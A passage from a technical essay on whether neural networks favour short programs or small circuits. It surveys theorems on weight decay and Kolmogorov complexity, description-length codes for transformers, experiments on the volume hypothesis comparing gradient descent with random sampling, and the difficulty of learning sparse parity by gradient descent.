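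Musat also tried to define a prior directly from the smallest total weight that can compute each function, with probability falling exponentially as this weight grows. No such prior can add up to 1. There are roughly 2^1,000 programs of 1,000 bits, and the smallest networks for them have a total weight of about 100 units. Each unit would have to reduce the probability by a factor of at least 2^10 to keep the sum of their probabilities from exceeding 1. For programs of a million bits, the total weight is about 50,000 units and the factor would have to be at least 2^20. The required factor keeps growing with program length, so no fixed factor is enough.

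These results rule out a simple way to get a program prior from small weights, but not the prior itself. A network can compute a simple function even if millions of its weights are nonzero, as long as the unneeded ones do not disrupt the computation. Musat leaves open whether distributions with unlimited m produce a reasonable prior over programs. This case matters most in practice because the usual random starting weights are almost all nonzero. Bushnaq's construction is also meant to handle this case, since its leftover neurons have nonzero weights that should not affect the computation. Musat also leaves open the possibility of drawing the network's size at random along with its weights.

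### Short programs on which machine?

Even if the program-to-network conjecture were proved, the network would favour programs that are short on one particular machine, the one it can simulate. Sterkenburg's objection that no measure of simplicity is neutral would still apply. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this objection and replace simplicity with accessibility. Their ideal learner is a version of Solomonoff's whose programs can look up all the information the learner already has, such as software libraries or earlier data. A program counts as short if it needs few bits beyond that information. If a better programming language is available, a short program can look up that language's interpreter, so the choice of original machine matters much less.

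They prove that a rival predictor can beat this learner by at most the amount of extra information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. This bound is more useful than one based on the total length of the rival's code. A network with a billion random starting weights takes billions of bits to describe exactly, but those bits usually contain almost no information that helps to predict the labels, so they give the network almost no advantage.

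The theorem describes an ideal learner that no computer can run, so it does not establish what prior a real network has. On that question, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, for feedforward networks, a function occupies a disproportionately large region of a wide network's weight space if a much narrower network can compute it. The program-to-network conjecture would need a lower bound on volume like this one, but this bound favours functions that narrow networks can compute, and narrow networks are closer to small circuits than to short programs.

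Researchers have also tried to teach networks a program prior through their training data. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, whose work Ebtekar and colleagues describe, generated sequences with random programs and trained a network to predict them, so that it would approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. The data cannot fully explain success on unseen inputs, because any finite training set is compatible with arbitrary behaviour on other inputs. Part of the bias towards short programs must come from the architecture or the training method, and Ebtekar and colleagues recommend measuring this bias in networks before training.

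## Training objectives whose minimum is a short program

A function's volume depends on every weight setting that computes it, but the minimum of a training objective depends only on the best one, so an objective can favour short programs even if random weights do not. In Bushnaq's attempted proof, for example, each storage neuron that a short program leaves unused must still be kept inactive, which reduces the function's volume. If the objective penalises the size of the weights, that neuron's weights can all be zero, which adds nothing to the penalty. Random draws rarely produce so many zeros, which is why Musat's result for small weights does not easily extend to networks with independently drawn weights.

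The kind of simplicity that an objective rewards still depends on the architecture. Without a loop, the best-understood result concerns small circuits.

### Small weights and small circuits

Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list. Every layer has its own weights. The target functions take and return real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate, so Jacot measures a function's complexity by the number of gates a circuit needs to compute it to within an error ε.

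The link between weights and gates comes from deleting connections. Suppose we delete a network's connections at random and enlarge the surviving weights so that each weight keeps its average value. Deleting a weight does little harm if the weight is small or if the output hardly depends on it. This suggests the measure

R = Σ |θᵢ| × (how strongly the output depends on θᵢ)

About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original, by an approximate calculation. If R is 10 and the allowed error is 0.1, 10,000 connections are enough, whether the network started with a million or a trillion. A circuit of roughly that size can imitate the thinned network. The rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R that also accounts for how large each unit's value can get and how much later layers can amplify an error.

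To convert circuits to networks, Jacot replaces AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. None of these operations amplifies errors, so R grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates, with an additional increase for circuits that have many layers. Converting a network to a circuit squares R, so going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. Minimising R therefore guarantees only a circuit whose gate count is at most about the square of the smallest possible count. If the smallest circuit has 4,000 gates, the resulting circuit could have about 16 million. Jacot suspects that the gap is this large only when the smallest circuit's intermediate values are highly irregular.

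R behaves like a measure of circuit size because a repeated step needs new weights in every layer, and each copy adds to R. R also tends to be lower for smooth functions. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a tiny circuit, but a network with a small R can only approximate the jump with a slope. The experiments on random weights are hard to interpret because they mix simplicity and smoothness in the same way.

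Ordinary training does not minimise R. The standard penalty, weight decay, sums the squares of the weights regardless of how much each one affects the output. Jacot's rigorous version of R is also awkward to differentiate, so gradient descent could not easily use it.

The theorem is attractive mainly because it may make small circuits easier to find. For some functions, the number of gates grows faster than 1/ε² as the allowed error ε shrinks. Jacot shows that adding up many such functions creates almost no extra difficulty, because a circuit can combine many rough approximations of randomly chosen terms with a few accurate ones. The set of functions below a given level of difficulty is then convex up to a constant factor, meaning it contains the averages of its members. Convex problems have no false minima where a search can get stuck. Jacot estimates that language modelling is far inside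 this regime, with the number of gates growing as about 1/ε^18. He hopes to prove that gradient descent finds small circuits there, but no such proof exists yet.

### From small weights to a short program

Musat's looped transformer uses the same weights on every pass, so the penalty counts them once. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, and the penalty is the sum of |θᵢ|^p, where p = 2 gives ordinary weight decay. Let N be this sum divided by δ^p. If every nonzero weight has size δ, N is simply the number of nonzero weights. The theorem states that

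smallest N that computes f ≈ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its nonzero weights. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing, so the program leaves them out. At most about N neurons remain, so each weight matrix has at most about N rows and N columns. The program records the number of nonzero weights in each row, which takes a number of bits proportional to N for the whole matrix. It then records the column of each nonzero weight, which takes log₂ N bits per weight. Recording the weights' values also takes a number of bits proportional to N, since a weight of 5δ, for example, takes about five marks to write and adds at least five to N.

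Adding a fixed program that can run any looped transformer from such a list brings the total to N log₂ N bits plus a term proportional to N. No program for f is shorter than K(f), so N log₂ N must be at least roughly K(f). A network with very small weights can therefore compute only functions that have short programs.

### Storing a program in the pattern of zeros

The other half of the proof turns a program into a network. A weight of fixed precision can take only a few values, so its value stores only a few bits, but its position can store many more. There are 635,376 ways to place four nonzero entries in an 8-by-8 matrix, so the positions can store 19 bits, or nearly five bits per weight, even if all four entries have the same value. In larger matrices, each position can store more bits.

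Musat encodes a program of n bits in a b × b matrix, where b is about n/(log₂ n)². In this matrix, k entries are δ and the rest are zero. The network uses one pointer for the row and one for the column. On each pass through the loop, it reads one entry, going left to right along each row and then down to the next. A fixed part of the network writes the entries into the context, decodes them into the original program, and runs that program on a universal machine.

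The reader needs at most 11b + 10 additional nonzero weights. As n grows, this number becomes negligible relative to k, and k approaches n/log₂ n, so the upper and lower bounds meet.

They meet very slowly, however. The construction's own expression for k is n/(log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n), and the second term in the denominator is large for any program that anyone is likely to store:

| Program length in bits | Limit formula | Construction's expression | Ratio |
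|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 50,000 | 375,000 | 7.5 |
| 10^9 | 33 million | 97 million | 2.9 |
| 10^12 | 25 billion | 54 billion | 2.1 |

For a million-bit program, log₂ n is about 19.9 and 4 log₂ log₂ n is about 17.3, which leaves only 2.7 bits per weight. The matrix has 2,518 rows and columns, so the reader adds almost 28,000 weights to the 375,000.

Part of this excess comes from a rough estimate in the proof. A matrix of that size with 375,000 nonzero entries could actually store about two million bits. Counting exactly and choosing a better b reduces the total to about 160,000 weights, including the reader, which is still more than three times what the limit formula gives.

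With ordinary weight decay the gap can be much wider, because most of the reader's weights have size 1 rather than δ. If δ is 1/16 and the penalty is a sum of squares, a weight of size 1 adds as much to the penalty as 256 of the weights that store the program. In Musat's design for a million bits, the reader would then contribute about 5.8 million to N, far more than the program. A better reader might add less, but the limit formula is a poor estimate of the smallest penalty at this size.

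The construction is also slow. It reads one matrix entry per pass, so it needs 6.3 million passes to load a million-bit program before decoding can start. The looped language models in the experiments described earlier averaged between 4 and 32 passes. Musat's theorem allows any number of passes and does not penalise them, which is why it involves K rather than the time-bounded K^t. With a realistic limit on passes, the minimum could be quite a different network.

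### How strong the weight decay must be

Making the weights small is useful only if the network also fits the data. Musat therefore compares two objectives. The first is the usual one, in which λ sets the strength of weight decay:

(bits needed to encode the labels given f) + λ × (smallest sum of |θᵢ|^p that computes f)

The second is the description length under a program prior:

(bits needed to encode the labels given f) + K(f)

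The first penalty grows as K/log K, so it does not match the second by itself. λ must be close to δ^(−p) log₂ C to make up for the missing logarithm, where C is the smallest possible value of the second objective. If C is a million bits, each nonzero weight of size δ should add about 20 bits to the loss. Musat proves that, with this choice of λ, the best network's total description length divided by C approaches 1 as the tasks become more complex. The network may still compute a different function from the shortest description.

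Nobody can compute C in general, but λ depends only on its logarithm. An estimate ten times too high would raise the penalty from 19.9 to 23.3 bits per weight, and the effect of such errors vanishes in the limit. A much larger error matters, because if λ were half its correct value, the objective would still fall when nearly two extra bits of program saved only one bit of loss, which encourages overfitting.

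The formula applies to the loss summed over all the data. Most training code averages the loss over examples, so λ must be divided by the number of examples. With a million examples, the penalty of 20 bits per weight becomes 0.00002 bits. Developers of large models usually shrink the weights in a separate step after each gradient update, which is not quite the same as adding a penalty to the loss.

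The list of nonzero weights also gives a bound on errors. Suppose a network with N nonzero weights fits n random training examples perfectly and halts on every input. With high probability, its error rate on new examples from the same source is less than about (N log₂ N)/n, plus a term proportional to N/n and a small term for the chance that the training sample was unrepresentative. For N = 1,000 and a million examples, the leading term is 1%. The total number of weights does not appear in the bound, so adding zero weights would not change it. This helps to explain how a very large network can generalise, provided that training has made N small.

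### Choosing a code for the weights

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, start from the description length and ask how to charge for the weights. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have a set of inputs, while only the sender has the labels. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model and then the labels, encoded with that model's predictions. If the two have agreed on a prior α over models h, the total cost is

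−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, h)

The prior determines the first term, and the second is the usual training loss in bits. Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if its minimum exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This requires only that, for each computable function f, at least one setting of the weights computes f and has a code length within a constant of K(f). The other settings that compute f can have arbitrarily long codes.

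This makes such codes easier to design but limits their use. A network trained on a different objective may compute a simple function with weights that the code describes very inefficiently. The network's description length would then be a poor measure of the function's complexity.

No finite transformer can compute every computable function, so Shaw and colleagues consider a family of transformers with growing limits on the number of Turing machine steps (R_t) and the number of cells on each tape (R_s). They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, at every pair of limits, its minimum code length is within a constant of the shortest description that uses a program within those limits. The constant must not grow with the limits or depend on the data.

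Their first theorem states that such codes exist for transformer encoders, which process the whole input at once. The proof uses a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. The construction puts R_s extra tokens in front of the input and stores one program bit in the embedding of each extra token, the list of numbers that represents it. The other weights act as an interpreter. Each layer runs one step of the Turing machine, and all layers share the same weights, so the interpreter does not grow with the number of steps.

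The prior in this proof gives probability 2^−ℓ to the compiled weights for a program of ℓ bits, and zero to all weights the compiler would not produce. This is enough to prove existence but useless for training, because almost every small change to the weights would make the objective infinite, and gradient descent would have no gradient to follow.

### Making unused weights free

The second theorem replaces this prior with one that gradient descent can use. The network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The penalty for each weight is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution and the prior, which measures in bits how far the distribution departs from the prior. This penalty is large for a weight whose exact value matters and zero for one whose distribution equals the prior.

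The prior is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves. Groups of weights share one mixture, and training adjusts its shape. For the weights that store the program, the best mixture has two very narrow peaks of equal height, at −1 and +1. Storing a bit means choosing one of the peaks, which adds exactly one bit to the training objective. Each weight beyond the end of the program keeps both peaks, so its distribution equals the prior and it adds nothing. The random values of these weights don't affect the output, because the interpreter never reads them.

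This training objective builds in the padding argument. Unlike the leftover neurons in Bushnaq's transformer, the leftover weights here add nothing to the objective, and each program bit adds exactly one bit, apart from a constant for the interpreter and the prior. But Shaw and colleagues get this result by choosing the prior and letting training adjust it, so their theorem does not establish that ordinary random weights behave the same way.

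A single bell curve would not work as well. Suppose the prior for a weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the weight's sign stores the bit. To make the sign reliable, the weight's distribution must be narrow compared with its distance from zero, which moves it away from the prior. Storing one bit this way takes at least about 1.7 bits if the sign has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and about 2.3 bits if the chance is one in a million. A 1,000-bit program would need about 2.3 bits for each bit stored to have a 99.9% chance of containing no errors.

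The theorem also requires layers to share their weights, because otherwise the description length of the interpreter would grow with R_t. Weights in the same column of the embedding table must also share a mixture, or the description length of the prior would grow with R_s.

### What happens when the ingredients are removed

Shaw and colleagues also analyse simpler two-part codes that use quantisation, an adaptive prefix length and weight sharing across layers. Quantisation restricts the weights to a few values. The adaptive prefix length lets the sender choose how many program tokens to use, and transmitting this choice takes about log₂ R_s bits. Shaw and colleagues calculate how the bound on the model's description length changes as they remove these features one after another. The last column of the table shows their bounds for a hypothetical 1,000-bit program, with room for a million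 tape cells and 10,000 steps. It assumes one weight per program token, 5,000 interpreter weights per layer, and 16 bits per weight without quantisation.

| Ingredients kept | Bound, up to a constant | Example in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All three | ℓ + log R_s | 1,020 |
| Adaptive length and weight sharing | O(ℓ) + log R_s | 16,020 |
| Weight sharing only | O(R_s) | 16 million |
| None | O(R_s) + O(R_t) | 816 million |

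The first three figures leave out the constant cost of a single interpreter, which would be up to 80,000 bits here.

Removing quantisation multiplies the number of bits needed to send the program, but longer programs still need more bits than shorter ones. Without the adaptive length, the sender has to send the whole memory even if the program is tiny, so the bound no longer depends on the program's length. Removing weight sharing makes the number of bits grow with the running time as well, as it does for a circuit that lists every repetition of a loop. These are upper bounds from one construction, and a better code might give lower ones even without some of these features.

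Where the network stores the program also matters. Shaw and colleagues consider putting it in the feedforward layers, because most of a language model's weights are there. The number of weights their construction needs is then proportional to ℓ², and standard low-rank compression does not help. The number of entries in Musat's matrix also grows almost as fast as the square of the program's length, but nearly all of them are zero. These zeros add nothing to the weight decay penalty, but they do lengthen a code that uses the same number of bits for every weight.

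The most practical of these codes may be the one that keeps the network fixed and searches for a short prompt. If the program tokens must come from a fixed vocabulary, they are already quantised, and the bound of ℓ + log R_s applies to the encoders in the proof. Shaw and colleagues suggest, without proof, that a similar bound might hold for ordinary language models, which could use chain of thought to run for more steps. The description would then not grow with the number of steps, even if each layer had different weights.

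### The minimum may be out of reach

All these theorems concern global minima, the best solutions among all allowed weight settings. Musat's objective is minimised over networks of every size, and no training method can always find the minimum. If one could, a short program could use it to find a string that has no short program, the same contradiction that arose earlier for functions.

Limits on time and memory remove this obstacle, because a computer can then try every program in turn. But there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, so the search is possible only in principle. Finding the smallest circuit is similarly hard, and Jacot's convexity result does not yet give a fast way to find it.

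These are worst cases, so gradient descent could still find short programs for many tasks that people care about. The theorems provide no evidence that it does, and in Shaw and colleagues' test on parity, training from random weights ended at a much higher objective value than a solution they had built by hand.

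## Whether gradient descent ends where the volume is

If nearly all the weights that fit the training data also do well on new examples, almost any method of fitting the data will generalise, and gradient descent need not minimise a special objective. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) named this the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, and proposed it as an alternative to the common view that gradient descent itself steers networks towards good solutions. What we know about random weights, such as any bias towards small circuits or short programs, applies to trained networks if the hypothesis is right, but may tell us little about them otherwise.

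### Learning by guessing

Guess and Check tests the hypothesis directly. It draws random weights until a network gets every training example right, and keeps that network. The method uses no gradients, so any success on new examples must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

Suppose a random network computes the target function with probability p. The target fits any correctly labelled training set, so Guess and Check needs at most about 1/p guesses on average. To see how many examples it needs, imagine writing down the list of guesses before the data arrive. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs gets N random examples right with probability at most e^(−εN). With about 1/p guesses on the list, the chance that any bad one slips through is at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How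 Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, make this precise. The error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

For p = 2^−30 and ε = δ = 5%, Guess and Check takes about 640 examples and a billion guesses. For p = 2^−1,000, it takes about 14,100 examples but 10^301 guesses. It is therefore useless as a training method for most targets, even when it needs only a modest amount of data.

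The number of examples Guess and Check needs depends on the target only through log(1/p). If volume followed program length, so that p was about 2^−K(f), it would need roughly 0.7 K(f)/ε examples, regardless of the program's running time. If volume followed circuit size, it would need more examples as the number of gates grew.

### SGD as an approximate sampler

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often training and random sampling produce each function. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 1.3 × 10^30 functions. They trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each function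 appeared. Guess and Check could never fit 10,000 examples, so for comparison they drew a million functions from the infinite-width Gaussian approximation, restricted to functions that fit the training data.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the outcomes under both SGD and random sampling, and their frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Experiments with other optimisers, convolutional networks and pictures of clothing gave similar results.

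Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the enormous differences in volume between functions. If one function fills a region of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than another's, gradient descent probably reaches it from many more starting points. This argument should fail when no small group of functions dominates, and it did when they randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD then had an error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random sampling. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the sampler's results but only 24.3% of SGD's.

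Because the infinite-width approximation is a kernel method, the experiment leaves open what happens on a target that needs many intermediate steps. Training settings also affected the error. With the optimiser Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 examples increased it from 1.13% to 2.67%. That increase is small compared with the 50% error of guessing, but large when comparing two good networks.

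### Fitting sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues ran Guess and Check itself. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to tell two classes of images apart from between 2 and 32 training examples. The training sets had to be this small because a classifier that guessed at random would label all 32 examples correctly only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

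LeNet can fit such a training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet Guess and Check did about as well as SGD, though only among networks with similar training losses. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would otherwise look much better, because Guess and Check mostly finds networks with higher losses. They also trained on larger sets with methods that search without gradients, for example by changing one weight at a time. These methods were about as accurate as SGD, but they note that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. The network such a search finds depends on the path it takes, as it does with SGD.

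Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the match between SGD and Guess and Check to the starting weights. They used each method to generate 2,000 networks that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD rose to 96.3% while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

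Large starting weights hurt SGD because they produce large outputs. As soon as every training image is classified correctly, the loss and gradients are almost zero, and training practically stops. Guess and Check doesn't have this problem because, in this network, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant rescales both outputs without changing which is larger.

Once a network fits the data, scaling up its weights lowers its loss, so a fair comparison of losses must first correct for scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by a product of the layers' overall weight sizes. Peleg and Hein object that this product is only loosely related to how sharply the output can change, and that the relation shifts with width, so they divided by the steepest slope they found on the data instead. Wider networks from Guess and Check were more accurate at a given loss under the first correction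 but less accurate under the second. Average test accuracy, which needs no correction, stayed roughly constant for Guess and Check as width increased but improved for SGD.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check found. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD kept pushing the decision boundary away from the examples, and so moved from the typical region to one that generalises better. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for very small training sets.

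It is weaker evidence about larger ones. With 16 examples, Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem guarantees an error below 50%, with 80% confidence, only if at least about a third of all random networks compute the target. So many functions fit 16 examples that volume does not single out one with low error.

### Estimating volume with a random walk

Methods from statistical physics can estimate volumes far too small to find by guessing weights at random. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one to a small network that classifies points on a spiral. Among weights with no training errors, the largest volume was at very high test accuracies, and these accuracies rose with the network's depth.

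In a later study, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger training sets and estimated how volume is distributed over training loss and test performance using molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating moving particles. According to Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, the volume at low training loss peaked at a test performance equal to or better than that of well-tuned SGD in many of their models. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared once the network was wide enough.

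Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein, and tested sizes in between. Every weight in their networks is either −1 or +1, so volume is a matter of counting. Their base model has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. Random draws almost never fit the training set, so they estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight space that learns to avoid the common outcomes:

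1. Set the estimate of g to 1 and the visit count to 0 for every pair (A, Q). Set a correction factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between three and nine in these experiments, and measure the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by f and add one to its visit count.
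5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visit counts are nearly equal, for example until the lowest is above 80% of the average. Then reset the counts, replace f by its square root and continue.

Suppose one pair has a million times as many settings as another. At first the walk visits it far more often, but each visit raises its estimate and makes it harder to enter again. The walk visits both pairs equally often only when this penalty cancels the difference in the number of settings, and the ratio of the two estimates is then about a million. Repeatedly taking the square root of f makes the corrections finer, and Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f had fallen from 1 to 2^−17.

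To save time, they ran four or six walks at once in overlapping ranges of accuracy, let the walks exchange settings, and joined the resulting curves. They counted only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a band about ten points wide around the peak. Each step still required classifying all 10,000 test images, and the longest run took 645 hours.

Among the settings that fit every training image, the numbers fall so steeply on both sides of the peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near it. The peak therefore gives the accuracy that Guess and Check would reach. For comparison, they trained the same networks by gradient descent, with a method that adjusts real-valued weights but rounds them to −1 or +1 when it computes the output. These are the results for the base model on handwritten digits, with ten classes:

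| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Lead in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Gradient descent's lead fell from between 21 and 30 points with 30 images to between 5 and 14 points with 600, across three networks and two data sets. For a deeper network on the digits, though, the lead rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The table's figures are for gradient descent on the whole training set at once. When Pakman and colleagues used small batches, the base model's lead on the digits fell further, to 6.7 points, but in three of the six cases the lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images.

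They conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. The last column of the table makes this less clear. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the relative gap widened. On pictures of clothing, the base model's ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

We would also expect one method's lead over another to shrink whenever both eventually learn the target, even if they favour quite different functions along the way. Accuracy alone therefore can't establish that gradient descent samples functions by volume. Mingard and colleagues' comparison of individual functions is a better test, but it depends on the infinite-width approximation. Counting functions in the finite networks that Pakman and colleagues used would avoid both problems, though those networks have binary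 weights and ordinary networks have continuous ones.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test data as well as the network, so the large volume of good solutions cannot be a property of the weight space alone. They treat it as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions. That leaves the question of which targets have enough volume for random sampling to learn them.

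### Targets that a narrow network can compute

Buzaglo and colleagues answer this for targets that some narrow network, the teacher, can compute. A wider network of the same depth, the student, computes the same function if some of its units copy the teacher's and the rest have no effect. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. If every unit also has an adjustable scale, setting that scale and the bias to zero silences the unit and leaves its incoming weights free. The chance p of drawing such a student then satisfies

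log₂(1/p) ≤ Σ (d*ₗ d*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ) log₂ Q,

where the sum runs over the layers, and d*ₗ and dₗ are the widths of the teacher and the student in layer l.

In an example with 100 inputs, two hidden layers and 16 possible values for each weight, the teacher has 10 units per hidden layer and the student has 1,000. The bound is 20,448 bits, while a full list of the student's weights takes about 4.4 million bits. The theorem implies that Guess and Check would need about 284,000 examples to get the error below 5%. Without the adjustable scales, the student has to silence its unused units by zeroing their connections to the copied units, which raises the bound to 48,084 bits.

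Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from a realistic case, the image classifier ResNet50, which has an error of about 25% on the ImageNet data set. Their theorem would explain that error if there were a teacher with about 159,000 weights that used 5% of ResNet50's channels in each layer. Nobody knows whether such a teacher exists, and standard training might not find it if it does.

With continuous weights, the chance of an exact copy is zero, so Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, let the copied weights vary within small intervals. This works if the teacher tolerates small errors. Their general bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to the product of the teacher's and student's widths and depths. It depends on the teacher's depth because an error in an early layer can grow in every later one. Most of that factor disappears for teachers in which errors don't grow, much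 as error-correcting programs had more volume in Murfet and Troiani's analysis. Madhow and Wang also prove that a random network can fit some wrong labels and still be right on most new inputs, if few enough labels are wrong.

These results don't guarantee that a very wide network generalises. In the first bound, the term 2dₗ grows with the student's width, so for a fixed amount of data the guarantee eventually becomes useless. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that very wide networks can in fact fail to generalise. The task they study is recovering a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In the simplest version, the network's guess is the product of several weight matrices.

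As these matrices get wider, the entries of their product behave increasingly like independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting the measurements then reveals nothing about the unmeasured parts of the matrix, and Guess and Check does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, any advantage over such a draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Gradient descent, however, provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer version with small starting weights and suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that Guess and Check can be worse than gradient descent.

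Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, so it is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the probability that Guess and Check fails falls roughly as one over the depth. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements, Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict.

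Depth helps here because the target has the structure that deep products favour. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, more layers made Guess and Check worse, and Pakman and colleagues found mixed effects. There is no reason to expect depth to have the same effect for every target.

### Loops and recurrent networks

Chiang et al., Peleg and Hein, Zhang et al., and Pakman et al. all tested feedforward networks. Mingard et al. included one recurrent network, an LSTM, which uses gates to control what its hidden state keeps from step to step. It learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using 45,000 examples. Across 10,000 training runs, the functions it learned correlated reasonably well with those from the infinite-width approximation. But the words in a review largely show whether it is positive regardless of their order, so the task hardly requires a long computation. Fifty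 test reviews also give little information about length generalisation.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like a trained language model, Pythia 31M. An estimate for one good model cannot settle the volume hypothesis, because that would also require estimating the volume of worse models that fit the same text.

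In theory, loops should help Guess and Check, because a looped student has to copy the teacher's block and silence the unused units only once. Buzaglo and colleagues' counting argument gives 8,400 bits for a teacher block of 10 units in a student block of 1,000, with 16 values per weight and excluding the input and output layers, regardless of the number of passes. The number of examples that Guess and Check needs would then not grow with running time, as one would expect from a program prior. However, 8,000 of those bits are for silencing unused units, the same kind of fixed penalty that weakened Bushnaq's construction.

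The feedforward experiments are a poor guide to whether gradient descent would share this bias in a looped network. Mingard and colleagues assume in their explanation that regions with more volume are also easier to reach. In a looped network, each weight acts on every pass, so small changes can compound. A change that makes a hidden value grow by 10% per pass makes it nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 passes. The weights that compute a short program could therefore make up a good share of those that fit the data and still be hard to reach in small steps.

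A direct test would apply the Wang-Landau method to a small looped network with binary weights, on a task with a short program and a long running time, and measure accuracy on inputs longer than those in the training set. A peak at high accuracy would mean volume favours the general program. Training the same network by gradient descent would then show whether it ends up there too. Without such a test, the argument that trained looped networks favour short programs has to rely on evidence about gradient descent from networks that cannot loop.

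## Why gradient descent can miss a short program, and how intermediate steps help

Much of what theorists know about the limits of gradient descent comes from one family of target functions, the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. Suppose a network is trained on random 64-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of the bits in the same 32 positions, but is not given those positions. A circuit of 124 gates can compute this function, and so can a program made of a short loop and a 64-bit list marking which bits to count. A learner that favoured small circuits or short programs could identify the function from a modest number of examples, but ordinary gradient descent fails to learn it.

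### Linear algebra finds the subset

Let s_i be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one equation. The sum of s_i over the input bits that are 1 is odd when the label is 1 and even when it is 0. With three bits, suppose the inputs 001, 011 and 110 all have the label 1. The input 001 gives s₃ = 1. The input 011 gives an odd s₂ + s₃, so s₂ = 0, and 110 gives an odd s₁ + s₂, so s₁ = 1. The subset consists of bits 1 and 3.

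Gaussian elimination solves such equations for d bits in about d³ steps. For 64 bits, 74 random examples are enough to identify the subset with probability above 99.9%. Each wrong subset matches all 74 labels with probability 2^−74, and there are fewer than 2^64 wrong subsets, so the probability that any of them does is below 2^−10.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on the subset

Gradient descent does not combine equations. It averages the effect of a small weight change over many examples. If f is the network's output and h is the target, the gradient of the squared error ½(f − h)² is the average of

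f∇f − h∇f

and only the second term involves the target. For each weight, this term is the correlation between the target and the slope of the output with respect to that weight, which the network alone determines.

When labels are written as +1 and −1, any two different parities are uncorrelated. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 agrees with the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 only when bit 3 is 0, which is half the time. A guess about which bits are in the parity therefore does no better when it is wrong about one bit than when it is wrong about all of them. No function can correlate strongly with many parities, because its squared correlations with all 2^d parities of d bits add up to its mean square. The average squared correlation is therefore only 2^−d times that mean square.

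Adding up these shares over all the weights gives a bound that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved for any differentiable network:

variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ G²/2^d

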